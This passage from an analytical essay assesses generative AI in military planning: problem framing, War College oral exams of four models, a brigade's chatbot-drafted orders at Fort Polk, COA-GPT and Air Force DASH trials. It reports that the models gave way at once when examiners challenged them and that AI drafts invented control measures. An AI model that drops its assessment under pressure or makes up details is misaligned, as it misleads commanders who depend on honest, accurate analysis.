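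Once the problem is stated, the team chooses an operational approach, the broad actions that should turn the present state into the desired one. Planners often draw it as several lines of effort, each running from tasks through objectives to the end state. The staff receives the problem statement, a first version of the commander's intent, and planning guidance that includes the approach. Commanders can do this before or during the MDMP. If they have to act at once, they can issue an order first and return to framing later.

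The frame is provisional. The 2012 publication lists events that should make a commander consider reframing, including a lack of progress, a failed assumption, a new mission and a catastrophic change in the situation. The list sensibly includes unexpected success as well. If Newland's generals surrendered in two days, it would show that the team was wrong to believe the generals would never give up power.

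### Why a framing error survives

The rest of the plan builds on the frame. The commander's intent and the operational approach lead to a concept of operations, then to supporting schemes for intelligence, fires and supply, and finally to tasks for each unit.

Suppose the Newland team had decided that General E was the problem. The staff would draft courses of action for capturing the general, perhaps a helicopter raid and a ground advance on the capital. They would wargame each one against the palace guard, compare them for speed and casualties, and give the commander a sound recommendation. They could do every step perfectly without asking whether the defence force would install another general a week later, because these later steps test plans against the frame and rarely test the frame itself.

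A late deployment can still force a change of approach, but it can't show that the approach is aimed at the wrong thing.

The U.S. Army pamphlet of 2008 distinguishes five things a command can learn from its operations:

- how to carry out the current course of action better
- whether to switch to another one
- whether the broader design is producing results
- whether the frame needs adjusting
- whether the command's own ways of learning suit the problem

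According to the pamphlet, doctrine at the time dealt properly only with the first two. Software that tracks progress against a plan has the same limitation, because it would record the capture of General E as a success.

One safeguard in the pamphlet is that commanders must get their superior's approval for the problem statement before analysing the mission. This helps only if the superior sees the situation differently. If both headquarters already think of an insurgent group as "terrorists" rather than "freedom fighters", to use the 2012 publication's example, they are likely to approve the same kind of solution.

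### Abduction and the claim that AI lacks it

The Newland problem statement is a hypothesis that would explain a set of facts, so a team arrives at it by abduction. An invented case shows how abduction differs from deduction and induction. A battalion has watched an enemy position for three weeks. One night a patrol sees enemy engineers removing mines from in front of their own trenches.

Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If no vehicle can cross a minefield without a cleared lane, and the southern minefield has no cleared lane, then no vehicle can cross it. The conclusion must be true if both premises are.

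Induction generalises from past cases. The engineers laid mines on each of the last twenty nights, so they will probably lay more on the next. The patrol has just seen that prediction fail.

Abduction starts from a surprising observation, such as a patrol seeing the enemy clear a gap in its own minefield. Armies don't normally weaken their own defences, but an army about to attack through that gap would have to clear it first. The patrol's battalion therefore has a reason to suspect an attack, but no proof, because the enemy may need the mines elsewhere or may want the patrol to see the work. The battalion can now deduce what else an attack would require, such as ammunition moving forward, and send patrols to look for it.

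Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that generative AI can reason inductively but that its design rules out abduction. They draw on the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and, by their account, found no meaningful pattern in them. Because a generative model predicts from patterns in existing text, they conclude that it has no basis for a prediction when a commander faces something new. They add that letting a model learn from simulations wouldn't solve this, because the simulations also depend on the available data.

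Labels such as "inductive" and "deductive" are too loose a basis for deciding who should do the work. The foreword to the 2008 pamphlet calls framing "heavily inductive" and the later planning deductive, which would make framing a promising job for a machine if machines are good at induction. But the foreword also says framing should produce "a well-framed problem hypothesis", and in the battalion's case the hypothesis came from abduction.

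Wilcox and Metcalf also define abduction loosely, as making inferences about problems that have no precedent, or deciding in the face of the unknowable. Yet the battalion suspects an attack because its officers know what armies do before attacking. Abduction usually uses precedent to explain a new situation, so training on past material doesn't rule it out for models or officers. Wilcox and Metcalf reply, in effect, that people turn ideas into understanding through lived experience. That may be true, but it doesn't identify an inference that a model can't make, and they turn to an exercise to find one.

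### The Taiwan exercise

On 1 July 2025, a class of US Army strategists on their basic course took part in a national security crisis exercise. They had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from a generative AI tool, Scale AI's Donovan. They settled on a policy far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan since it stopped being a popular news topic.

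This class, too, had left Taiwan out of its papers. Neither the scenario nor Donovan's output mentioned it. In Wilcox and Metcalf's view, the situation called for abductive reasoning, but Donovan could only return predictions based on its training data.

The exercise doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It happened once, with one tool and no comparison group, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They describe Donovan as running on GPT-4o in a Pacific wargame later that month. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about what later models can do. They also don't report what the students asked, which matters because asking a tool to improve a paper on cyber retaliation is very different from asking it to list what the paper has missed.

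Taiwan is also an odd example of something without precedent. It comes up so often in writing about a conflict between the United States and China that a system completing familiar patterns should have mentioned it. More likely, the tool kept to the material it had, as a junior officer might. Failing to look beyond that material is a real fault, but a different one from being unable to form hypotheses.

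The students also missed Taiwan, and nobody concludes from this that Army strategists can't reason abductively. The facilitator noticed the gap because they had seen the exercise many times and could compare this class with earlier ones, which is induction. They then used the news to explain the gap, which is abduction.

The episode does support a narrower warning. When a team gives an AI tool the team's own framing of a problem, the tool may refine that framing without adding what is missing. To find out how often this happens, researchers could remove an important factor from a scenario and give it to many teams, some with AI and some without. They could then count how many teams noticed the omission and check whether asking the tool directly for missing factors helped.

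### Four models take the War College's oral examination

The US Army War College has since tested newer models more systematically. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports on a pilot called MilBench, which used the oral examination that the college's students take after their core courses. Examiners choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen beforehand. The student speaks for five minutes on each question, then answers ten minutes of follow-up questions on any topic the examiners choose. The examiners grade strategic thinking, communication and the integration of course concepts, and a student needs at least a B in each.

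In February and March 2026, eight faculty members in three panels examined four commercial models by voice. They gave the models no course materials, asked each one two or three questions and pressed it with follow-ups. The table shows the grades on the college's scale, where 4.33 is an A+.

| Model | Mean | Letter grade | Lowest and highest category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 3.33–4.33 |
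| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 2.67–3.67 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 |

All four models passed on their combined grades, although ChatGPT's lowest score was a B-, which the rubric counts as unsatisfactory. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the calculation probably overstates the certainty because it treats the category scores as independent, and an examiner who liked an answer would tend to mark it up in every category. The examiners also knew that the answers came from AI. One gave grades averaging in the A range but rated the models below average to failing in a later survey.

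Boyce and colleagues think that unscripted follow-up questions test "something closer to abductive reasoning" than a fixed list can. If so, the four passes are evidence against the claim that AI can't reason abductively. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless present the pilot as support for Wilcox and Metcalf, and cite the Taiwan exercise again. The two groups overlap, since Metcalf was one of the examiners.

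The models' behavior under questioning supports that side better. All of them tended to give way rather than defend a position. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied at once, "Of course. You're right." Students also give way to examiners, as Boyce and colleagues acknowledge, but the habit matters a great deal in framing. The 2008 pamphlet calls for members of a planning team to be free to hold minority views and contradict officers who outrank them. A model can't do this if it drops its reading of a problem as soon as a colonel objects.

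Some models also kept returning to one theme whatever the question. In answers to one panel, ChatGPT's theme was deterrence theory and Gemini's was defence management. When the examiners let the models choose a regional command to discuss, every one chose the Indo-Pacific, probably because so much public writing concerns that region. Claude named China as an adversary without prompting, while Gemini described Chinese activities at length but did not use the word "China" until an examiner pressed it. Because models differ in this way, one tool's failure to mention Taiwan is weak evidence about generative AI in general.

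Most of the weaknesses came out in the follow-up questions, because experienced examiners could tell when an answer only sounded right. Boyce and colleagues conclude that knowing what to ask may now matter more than being able to answer, and they want the college to teach it. This is sensible advice for a college, and it suits framing because a planning team spends much of its time deciding what to ask. But MilBench didn't test whether the models could ask good questions, since the examiners asked all the questions. A test of framing would reverse the roles, for example by giving a model the version of Newland in which General E is the problem and seeing whether it asked who would take over next.

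### Comparing several machine framings

A model can also frame a problem so neatly that nobody notices a decision is missing. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues this from experience as a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan. Language models readily produce plans with balanced objectives and matching lines of effort. These plans look complete, but a campaign never has enough resources for everything, so someone has to decide which objective comes first and which can suffer. Denzel argues that analysis cannot find that priority in the data, because a commander has to impose it.

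In Newland, a model might propose separate lines of effort for reforming the army, breaking the cartels and bringing the refugees home, each with sensible tasks and its own measures of progress. A commander could approve the plan without deciding which line gets the only available engineer battalion, and would then have to decide in the middle of the operation, with less time.

U.S. Forces Japan had a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Its work combines military readiness, alliance management, policy implementation and diplomacy, which fall under different authorities and have different measures of success. Denzel's team asked language models, mostly Claude Sonnet on classified networks, to frame the command's purpose. Each framing was orderly but failed in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to another. The planners took this as a sign that no single frame would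 fit. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. The commander set priorities within each role instead of ranking the roles.

Denzel therefore recommends giving a commander several AI-generated framings, along with the staff's account of where each one fails, which shows where the commander has to choose. This is a good use of quick drafts, because a staff that has spent a week on one framing has reason to defend it. However, the evidence is one planner's account, and no second team tried the same problem without AI. The case also fits the argument imperfectly, because Denzel wants commanders to make one purpose dominate, while the solution in Japan left three roles unranked.

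A model will name a top priority if asked, so the balance that Denzel describes is partly a default that users can change. But nobody has to follow the model's ranking until a commander adopts it.

Comparing framings reveals an omission only if at least one framing includes what the others leave out. Five framings from one model may all fail to mention Taiwan, for example. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) gives a reason to expect shared omissions. Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach at Norway's military staff college, see several traditions of thinking about operations where many planners see only one.

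Planners in the Anglo-American tradition look for the enemy's centre of gravity by listing what the enemy can do, what it needs in order to do it, and which of those needs are vulnerable. The German tradition relies on *Schwerpunkt*, the point where a commander concentrates effort, and *Auftragstaktik*, its form of mission command. In this view, commanders create the decisive point by judging terrain, timing and opportunity as the fight develops, rather than discovering it through analysis. Soviet planners treated war as a system and aimed to put pressure on the enemy throughout its depth for long enough that it couldn't recover. Chinese doctrine also aims at the enemy's whole system, and adds the idea of *shi*, the potential of a situation, which a commander tries to shape.

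Each approach gives a different view of Newland. The U.S. Army's example is close to a centre-of-gravity analysis, since it traces General E's power to the defence force and names that force as the obstacle. A planner using the Soviet approach might target the troops, the cartels' money and the foreign equipment at the same time. A planner trained in the German tradition might give subordinates a general direction and wait for an opening, such as a mutiny in one garrison.

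Sookermany and Slensvik argue that current AI fits the centre-of-gravity tradition best, because it is good at recognising patterns, mapping networks and building predictive models. It therefore strengthens a habit staffs already have. In their planning exercises, student teams following the standard procedure quickly arrived at similar centres of gravity and courses of action. When instructors pushed teams to ask what kept the enemy's system going, or how its leaders understood risk, the teams' view of the problem often changed. Several teams that stayed with the problem longer reached very different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

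The exercises show how much a template can narrow people's thinking, but they didn't test AI, and Sookermany and Slensvik don't report whether the different conclusions were better. Their point about AI is strongest for software that maps networks. A language model has presumably read Soviet and German theory as well, so its bias would show in what it produces when nobody specifies a tradition. The favourite themes in MilBench show that models do have such defaults, although the centre of gravity wasn't among them.

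A staff could therefore ask for one framing from each tradition instead of five that follow no particular tradition, but it would still need time to argue about them. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers' training with AI to include compulsory periods of reflection, partly so that officers form their own judgement of the AI's output. For framing, a pause is most useful before anyone opens the tool, while the team's disagreements about the problem are still visible.

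## Staff work: from guidance to written orders

After a commander frames the problem and gives guidance, the staff turns that guidance into orders. In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI for much of this work at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Three captains on the brigade staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the rotation for the Modern War Institute. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave reporters another account that June, and Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

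The brigade had spent about a year preparing. The personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built a chatbot from a large language model and loaded it with doctrine and the brigade's procedures and formats. The missions were fairly conventional. A division headquarters sent the brigade its orders, and at one stage the brigade had to build and hold a defence. In the Army's 2008 scheme that is a medium-structured problem, so the rotation is weak evidence about missions like Ramadi.

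### Five uses of AI

When a division order arrived, the staff put it and its supporting documents into an AI tool, which listed the brigade's tasks, deadlines and limits and showed which units answered to whom. An order specifies some tasks, such as holding a ridge, and implies others needed to carry them out, such as clearing the only road up to the ridge. Officers checked the list, then sent the battalions a warning order, which tells them what is coming so they can start preparing. The captains say the warning order went out within an hour, and Bell says in under half an hour.

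This method is probably weakest on implied tasks, since they don't appear in the order. A tool that used only the material it was given, as the one in the Taiwan exercise probably did, could produce a tidy list that omits the road.

For mission analysis the staff used a separate tool that pulled the relevant facts out of the documents and arranged them as a draft. Officers still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions to make and how serious the risks were. The operations officer then went into the mission analysis briefing with a working draft instead of a folder of marked-up notes. According to the captains, a staff with a draft behaves very differently from one looking at empty paragraphs four hours into a 24-hour clock. They are surely right, but a draft can also anchor its readers, who may not realize, as they would with empty paragraphs, that they haven't done the thinking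 yet.

The captains attach most importance to using AI to turn spoken guidance into a written order. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a complicated defence, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and the brigade's contingency plans, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. This took 20 minutes, and transcription software recorded every word. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. Normally someone has to take notes, interpret them and write them up under the Army's headings, which takes hours and can distort what the commander meant.

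A draft made from a spoken order is also easier to check than a machine summary of a long document, because the officers who read it have just heard the plan. Starting from speech preserves the group discussion that McDowell and colleagues think helps a staff understand its own plan, since the tool can't draft anything until the officers have talked.

Once the plan existed, the staff used AI to keep its documents consistent. If the brigade decides to counterattack half an hour earlier, for example, the staff has to change the artillery schedule, the battalions' tasks, the timeline and the synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does in each phase. Keeping these documents consistent by hand takes a lot of effort. The brigade had an AI tool produce the first drafts, and the captains say this gave the staff more time to consider whether the plan was good.

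The brigade's executive officer, its second-in-command, also had an AI tool write hard questions to put to the staff. One was about the brigade's biggest vulnerability during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions towards the enemy. Another was about what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The executive officer took the questions into the meeting where the sections fit their plans together. This is a low-risk way to use a tool that is sometimes wrong, because a bad question wastes only a minute or so of that meeting.

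### What the brigade gained

The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below them. If 23 hours is a third, the battalions have 46 hours left to plan and rehearse.

Bell's example is the defence. Brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their order at about the time Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance, so the battalions have to plan and dig in at once. Bell says this brigade's order was ready 72 hours ahead. The battalions put in every planned obstacle, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports the 72 hours as the battalions' lead, but in the transcript Bell is talking about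 the brigade order, so the battalions still had to do their own planning within that time.

The staff also had more time for wargaming, a little over four hours on average, which Bell says was enough to play through several variations of a plan.

AI also saved a lot of work in intelligence. Drone sensors generated more than 25,000 spot reports, short notes of something seen on the battlefield, in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. The intelligence section's chatbot processed all of them. No section could read that many reports properly, so nobody can say what the chatbot left out of its summaries.

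The rotation had no control group, and the people who wrote about it had taken part in it. The captains say their pace was well above that of most brigades but give no figures for the others. The brigade also brought more than 500 drones, new electronic warfare equipment and new vehicles, any of which may have helped the defence hold. The figure for the spoken order is the most convincing, because a staff clearly can't type up a brigade order in 30 minutes, even without a control group for comparison. But that figure covers only the time to a first draft, and the captains don't say how long the corrections took.

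### The errors the staff caught

The drafts contained wrong unit designations, phase lines out of sequence, and plausible-sounding control measures that weren't in the original order. Calculated movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Control measures are the lines, areas and points on a map that keep units out of each other's way. Phase lines are control measures that commanders use to control how far units advance and when. If an order swaps two phase lines, a battalion may drive into an area that its own side is about to shell.

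The captains write that the section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as validated. But a staff can report only the errors that somebody noticed. The captains do not say how many errors were caught or estimate the time spent checking, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved in drafting was spent on proofreading.

The wrong movement times are more worrying than they look because people usually cite this kind of work as safe to give to machines. A column covering 60 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour needs three hours. A spreadsheet will get that right every time, but a language model may get it wrong if it writes a plausible number without doing the calculation. The captains' preference for giving AI the clerical work and keeping the conceptual work for people is a sensible rule about authority, but it doesn't separate reliable output from unreliable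 output. A staff would do better to have the model write the paragraph and ordinary software calculate the times.

As a remedy, the captains want one authoritative version of each document, a system for tracking changes, and a named person to validate each type of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

### Why people wrote the courses of action

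The brigade used AI before and after COA development, but not for the step itself. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer stood at the map and built the concepts by hand.

Bell's reason was technical: "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." The captains had broader reasons. They think drafting a course of action takes tactical imagination, a feel for terrain and the enemy, and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. They also say no machine should make decisions such as setting the commander's intent, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders, because officers are commissioned to take responsibility for them.

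Better software could remove Bell's objection, and planning software that calculates on a terrain model may already avoid it. The captains' point about responsibility would still hold however much the software improved, but it applies more to choosing a COA than to drafting one. A commander who picks from three options drafted by a captain is fully responsible for the choice, and would be just as responsible if software had drafted them.

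The rotation didn't test AI at this step either, because the plans officer never asked the tool for a COA. Bell may have been relying on trials from the year of preparation, but described none to the reporters. The brigade did show that a staff can leave AI out of COA development and still finish an order in 23 hours.

The brigade did use AI to "red team" its COAs, which means attacking a plan as an opponent would. A model that can't interpret terrain can't be a very good critic of a plan for fighting on it, but criticizing a plan carries different risks from writing one. Officers can discard a bad criticism, but if they adopt a flawed COA, it affects everything they write afterwards.

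### What Marine Corps students did with a similar tool

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a more mixed experience. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) covers the 2024–25 academic year, when a small number of students could use a language model in four of the college's five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu, one a teacher at the college and the other a graduate, used student surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most in mission analysis and less as planning went on. Those who kept using it in the later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned to use it well or because the people who got poor answers had stopped using it.

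Chapa and Cantu say the early peak occurs because mission analysis calls for producing new ideas (divergent thinking), while later steps narrow them down. The 101st also found AI useful in mission analysis, but mainly for extracting and sorting what was already in the documents, which isn't divergent thinking. A simpler explanation that would fit both cases is that mission analysis requires more reading than any other step.

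The students also wanted to use the tool more when they worked outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their training and often found the answers redundant. So the students wanted AI most in the jobs where they were least able to spot its mistakes. The section chiefs at Fort Polk, by contrast, presumably caught the invented control measures because they knew the original order. If an artillery officer fills in as a logistics planner with a chatbot's help, a logistician still needs to read the result.

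Most students at the college had little experience with such tools, which also helps explain why AI stayed marginal there. Their enthusiasm turned into frustration when they couldn't get useful products out of this one. They also tended to settle questions by talking to each other, which left little use for the tool. Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to use prepared prompts and consult the AI at fixed checkpoints. The brigade's spoken order suggests an easier way, because the officers kept talking and the software worked from what they said.

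### Smaller staffs

If software can draft the orders, a headquarters may need fewer people. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller staffs with AI agents, arguing that the present system, which dates back to Napoleon, is slow and gives China an easy target. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites an Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting and command software, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That figure is for targeting rather than planning, and much besides AI had changed in the meantime.

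Small headquarters are also harder to find. Bell's main command post fitted on three trucks with a tarpaulin, and the forward post used five Humvees. The staff ran cables instead of Wi-Fi and moved every 18 to 30 hours. Geronimo never located either post.

The "Machine Staff" proposal, which War on the Rocks published in October 2026, is more specific about whom to cut. It starts from the running estimate, each section's constantly updated assessment of the situation in its own field. Staffs often brief commanders on raw data instead of the conclusions they need. Each new specialty, such as cyber or space, adds expertise, but its section must also reconcile its work with every other section's. Going from six sections to ten raises the number of pairs to keep in agreement from 15 to 45.

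Under the proposal, AI would do most of the collecting, updating and briefing, and the staff cuts would fall mainly on the people who do that work now. The headquarters would keep the officers experienced enough to challenge the AI's output, and they would question its analysis instead of building their own. The Pentagon would try this in one headquarters first.

This is a better plan than giving every section a chatbot and leaving the organisation as it was. It fits what happened at Fort Polk, where drafting became quick and the section chiefs' checking became essential. But the proposal itself describes two risks: people who didn't build an analysis may trust it too readily, and a small staff has less redundancy. If a section of four officers loses its chief in the middle of a battle, three people still know the work, whereas a section of one officer and a machine would have nobody left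 who does. It could also lose the machine at the same moment if the network link is cut.

Cutting the people who produce information would also cause a problem that takes years to appear. Officers learn to find the weak assumption in an estimate largely by writing estimates and having them harshly criticized. An army that abolishes those junior jobs will save posts now, but ten years later it may have few people able to challenge the AI.

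### Planning without the tools

The other risk raised in the proposal is that a staff that always plans with AI will lose the ability to plan without it. The captains share this concern. They used their tools in what they call a benign, connected and unclassified environment, and many commercial models need a cloud connection that an enemy would try to break. They advise brigades to find out which tools still work on a bad connection and to rehearse planning with none at all.

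Bell had seen a similar dependence among the infantry. At a night exercise, a squad leader radioed a team leader about 10 metres away. After that, every unit in the brigade did its first live-fire runs without digital systems and added the systems back later. A staff could do the same by writing the first order of each exercise by hand. Instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College similarly argue in *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that students must understand the planning process before they use AI to speed it up.

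These are all precautions, since none of these officers measured a loss of planning skill. A brigade could measure it without much difficulty by timing its staff on an order without AI, letting them use AI for a year, and then repeating the same exercise with the tools switched off.

### GenAI.mil and Agent Network

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is giving such tools to everyone. Its GenAI.mil website opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the site added Grok and ChatGPT Mil at the end of August 2026. The site handles unclassified work, some of it sensitive, and the department offers ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy jobs such as planning, policy and logistics.

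Use has grown quickly. In May 2026, the department's chief AI officer told Congress that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By September, it had more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), out of a workforce of just over 3 million. Training is well behind. Stanley reported that a little over 30,000 people had been trained, or about one for every 40 users at the time, and the Marine students' frustration suggests that this is too few.

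Some units have reported large time savings. An agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But user counts alone don't show that staff work has changed. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that if a revolution in office automation is under way, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon".

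Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, is closer to command. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and builds on software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, and from Lumbra, a newer firm. The department says the agents don't select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. But MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials also expect the agents to recommend COAs, work that Bell's staff did by hand.

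## Generating courses of action

The US Army and the US Air Force have both tried having software develop courses of action, using two methods. In one, a language model writes a plan as text, and in the other, a search program tries combinations of routes, weapons, fuel and timings and keeps the ones that work. Some of the disagreement over whether AI can plan comes from applying results from one method to the other.

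### Writing a plan with a language model

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planner they built at the Army's research laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. That model is long out of date, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

In standing instructions, the researchers tell the model that it assists a military commander and give it a few lines of doctrine that list forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. The model must give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point on the map, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or go after a particular enemy unit. It must also explain why its COA is feasible, acceptable in losses and risk, suited to the mission and clearly different from the other COAs. Army planners apply the same tests, but the model only has to argue in writing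 that its COA passes them, and at this stage no part of the program calculates whether the argument is true.

Next, the user describes the mission. In the published test, a US task force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion. The test used the video game StarCraft II, which researchers had modified so that its units behaved like tanks, mechanized infantry and aircraft. The model received a sentence on the mission, a short paragraph with the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of the exact positions of all 16 friendly and 17 enemy units, though no real headquarters knows that much about its enemy.

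Within seconds, the model returned a named plan with a short description and a command for every unit, and the software drew the plan as arrows on a map. A user could then ask for changes in plain English. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made the same two comments on each plan. They first asked for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. They then asked for the scout alone to take one bridge while the other ground units split into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Finally, they ran the simulation, in which each unit followed its one order until the battle ended.

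A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. With text alone and no comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, or trial and error over many simulated battles. One of those programs had needed 112,000 battles and would need retraining for a new map. COA-GPT needs only a new description, which is a large advantage for a staff planning a battle it has not fought before. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score over 15 plays of the scenario.

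However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave orders only at the start, while the expert and the learned programs could keep adjusting theirs. For example, a tank unit ordered to reach the artillery will carry on into an ambush. The scoring partly hid these losses. A unit that crosses a bridge and then dies earns 10 points and loses 10, so its net score is zero, the same as that of a unit that never moved. As Goecks and Waytowich describe the scoring, taking Lion earned no points, even though that was the mission.

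The comparison also rests on less evidence than the 50 runs of each version suggest. Those runs were five plans played ten times each, and StarCraft II is almost deterministic, so ten runs of one plan are nearly identical. The comments presumably came from people who knew what would work in this scenario, and the request to split the force and attack the artillery nearly dictates the plan. The higher scores after the comments show that the model followed instructions, which is useful in an assistant, but not that it would have found the manoeuvre itself.

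### Searching for plans that fit

A bomber may be able to reach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and its own need for tankers, jammers and reconnaissance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind its new battle management system, gives this example in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley (2026). Four routes, three tankers, five take-off times and six ways of combining jammers and escorts would give 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 possible plans. For each plan, a program can calculate whether the fuel lasts, whether the tanker can reach the meeting point in time, and whether the jammer is in range when enemy radar can detect the bomber. It discards the plans that fail and ranks the rest by risk or arrival time. A battle manager can do these calculations for one plan, but not for all 360 before the target moves.

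A program like this checks only the limits that somebody has entered. If nobody has entered that a certain missile can't detect targets through cloud, the program will recommend that missile on a cloudy day, even though its arithmetic is correct. A language model is more likely to get the arithmetic wrong.

Developers can combine hand-written rules, which officers can inspect, with trained models, whose outputs are harder to explain. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that does this, in which a language model first reads the higher headquarters' plan. They also note that there are few public evaluations of complete systems because of secrecy.

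The US Air Force has published more than most, but it let the companies in its trials choose their own methods and has not named them. An outsider therefore can't tell how much a given tool relied on search and how much on a language model.

### The DASH trials of 2025

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They are based on a scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of these belong to battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during an operation. A battle manager decides whether something is worth acting on, which weapon or other means to use, and what else the action needs and in what order. Each DASH in 2025 lasted about two weeks and tested one of these decisions. Programmers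 wrote the software alongside the battle managers who would use it.

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software on a step that comes before planning in the usual sense, working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers ran one scenario with their normal equipment and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors at about the human rate. Because the software run came second, practice may explain some of the gain, though practice alone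 would hardly make a crew seven times faster.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested the choice of weapon for a known target. The choice can be difficult because, as battle manager Captain Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*), a single job may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, gave the best-known result, that people produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

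Some of the machine-generated plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude describes software that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud cover. A battle manager could easily miss this kind of error because the aircraft, weapon and target all look right.

Ohlund's figures for the same trial are more favorable. Software errors were about as common as human ones, and one vendor could have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90% by fixing a single algorithm. The two officers' accounts are compatible because the software produces so many options. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 30% of those are invalid, a battle manager receives 90 bad options per problem, regardless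 of how often people make errors on the same problem. Nobody reads 300 options, so the software's ranking largely determines which ones a battle manager considers.

The breadth of the list helped some participants. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that if he needed a closer look at something, he would first think of the RC-135, a reconnaissance plane. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger had no training in using the other services' equipment, but the software's data included all of it.

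DASH 3, in September 2025, tested courses of action (COAs) as a whole. Six companies and a military team built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem as the tools. They had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to generate COAs, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid. The organisers watched for hallucinations, meaning output that a model has made up, and saw none.

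### Joining the steps in 2026

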